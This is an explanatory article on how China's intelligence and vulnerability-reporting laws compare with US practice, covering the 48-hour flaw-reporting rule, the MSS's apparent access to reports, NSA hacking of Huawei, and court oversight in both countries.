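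Chen didn't mention China's own use of AI for hacking. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. Chen attacked foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and presented China as the open alternative. Anthropic had argued for export controls alongside its own figures on distillation. Chen and Anthropic each paired a warning with a policy they already wanted, so both warnings need checking against other sources.

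### What a company owes the state

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (June 2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn of it secret. Under the law, officers of the MSS, police intelligence and military intelligence can demand help, enter restricted places, question people, examine files and take over vehicles, communications equipment or buildings. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

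The law also sets limits. Intelligence work must respect human rights, officers must not abuse their powers or leak trade secrets, and anyone may report an abuse to the authorities, who must investigate and reply. Covert technical surveillance needs strict approval, but none of the law's 32 articles requires that approval to come from a judge.

The duty to help in Article 7 doesn't show that a particular company was asked or that it agreed, although Western officials often cite the article as proof that Chinese companies spy for the state. The law may not have changed much in practice. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes it as mainly putting existing practice into writing, while adding some significant new principles. American companies can't ignore their government either, but the secret orders they may receive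 cover particular kinds of data, whereas "assistance" in the Chinese law could mean almost anything.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Helping intelligence services | General duty on every organisation and citizen | Orders for particular data, often secret |
| Approval | Internal state procedures; no judge required | A secret court approves the rules for foreigners' messages; the FBI can demand basic records itself |
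| Reporting unfixed software flaws | Within 48 hours | Voluntary |
| Reporting serious break-ins | Within one to four hours for the more serious, since November 2025 | Within 72 hours for critical infrastructure, but not yet in force in early December 2026 |

PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026), the source for the Chinese deadlines for reporting break-ins, ranks them among the strictest in the world. A firm might have to report a break-in within a few hours.

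### How a bug report may reach the MSS

The rule on software flaws matters more to foreign companies. Since September 2021, firms doing business in China have had to report flaws in their own products, and in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the ministry and the product's owner. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, confirms that the 48-hour deadline still applies. The Chinese government may therefore know how to break into a program for days or weeks before anyone fixes it.

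Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, followed a report from there:

1. The industry ministry has to share the report with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the team that investigated the attack on the time centre.
2. CNCERT runs a database of flaws and gives selected partners access to it, so that they can protect their customers.
3. Those partners include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and a company known to have worked for the Chinese military.

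This shows that the MSS can see the reports, but not that hackers have used any of them. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the rule's first year and called the rule a "likely" cause, though Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data isn't a trend.

The ministry also gets flaws more directly, through its own database, to which its private partners must contribute. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies, employing at least 1,190 researchers, that supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, of which at least 141 are critical. They think the MSS "almost certainly" assesses the flaws for use in attacks. That is a judgement, but a spy service is unlikely to receive a critical flaw and not consider using it.

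Linklaters, a law firm, warns that the Chinese subsidiaries of American companies must report software flaws within two days, while American export rules may restrict what they can share, with penalties for breaking either set of rules. American companies that stay out of China have no duty to report, but the requirement still affects them because Chinese firms must report flaws they find in American software they use. In December 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, a component used in software around the world.

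The American system also passes company reports to an intelligence service, since some of what companies send to CISA goes on to the Pentagon. But companies choose to send this information, and it mostly describes attacks that have already happened. The NSA also collects unknown flaws, and John Bumgarner, a security specialist quoted by IEEE Spectrum, thought it would have searched Huawei's source code for them. But no American law requires Microsoft to report a newly found flaw to the government within two days.

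### Theft for rivals, and judges

The U.S. and Chinese governments spy on each other's companies, and both have agencies that repair computers in their own country and break into computers abroad. American officials say that China steals to help its own firms and that the United States does not. "We do not give intelligence we collect to U.S. companies," White House spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said after the Huawei reports.

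Critics found the distinction weak. *NSA Hacks Huawei* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Jack Goldsmith, a former Bush administration official, as saying that the revelations made the distinction look like "self-serving hairsplitting". The NSA took Huawei's source code regardless of its motive. According to one NSA document, Chinese firms were trying to make Western ones "less relevant", which is as much a commercial worry as a military one. American rivals could also benefit without seeing any stolen files, because suspicion of Huawei helped keep it out of the American market.

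Still, the distinction matters to a competitor. If the NSA had passed Huawei's code to Cisco, its American rival, Cisco could have copied it. The 2014 reports don't claim that this happened, but nobody outside the agency can rule it out, because the NSA won't discuss its operations. The evidence on the Chinese side is less complete than American officials suggest. The cases against i-Soon and APT10 show what hackers took and, in i-Soon's case, who paid, but they mostly don't show a Chinese company receiving the results. China doesn't publicly admit to any spying abroad, so its officials have no similar distinction to defend.

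The difference is clearer in the courts. American companies and campaigners can sue the security agencies, and a judge may side with them, though they often lose, as Twitter and EPIC did, and some of the orders they receive stay secret for years. A federal judge in California set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic, while a court in Washington upheld the other. China's intelligence law provides for complaints to the authorities, and MSS officers can search and detain people without a warrant. A Chinese company might still get its way through quiet negotiation, particularly if it is large and useful to the government, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.
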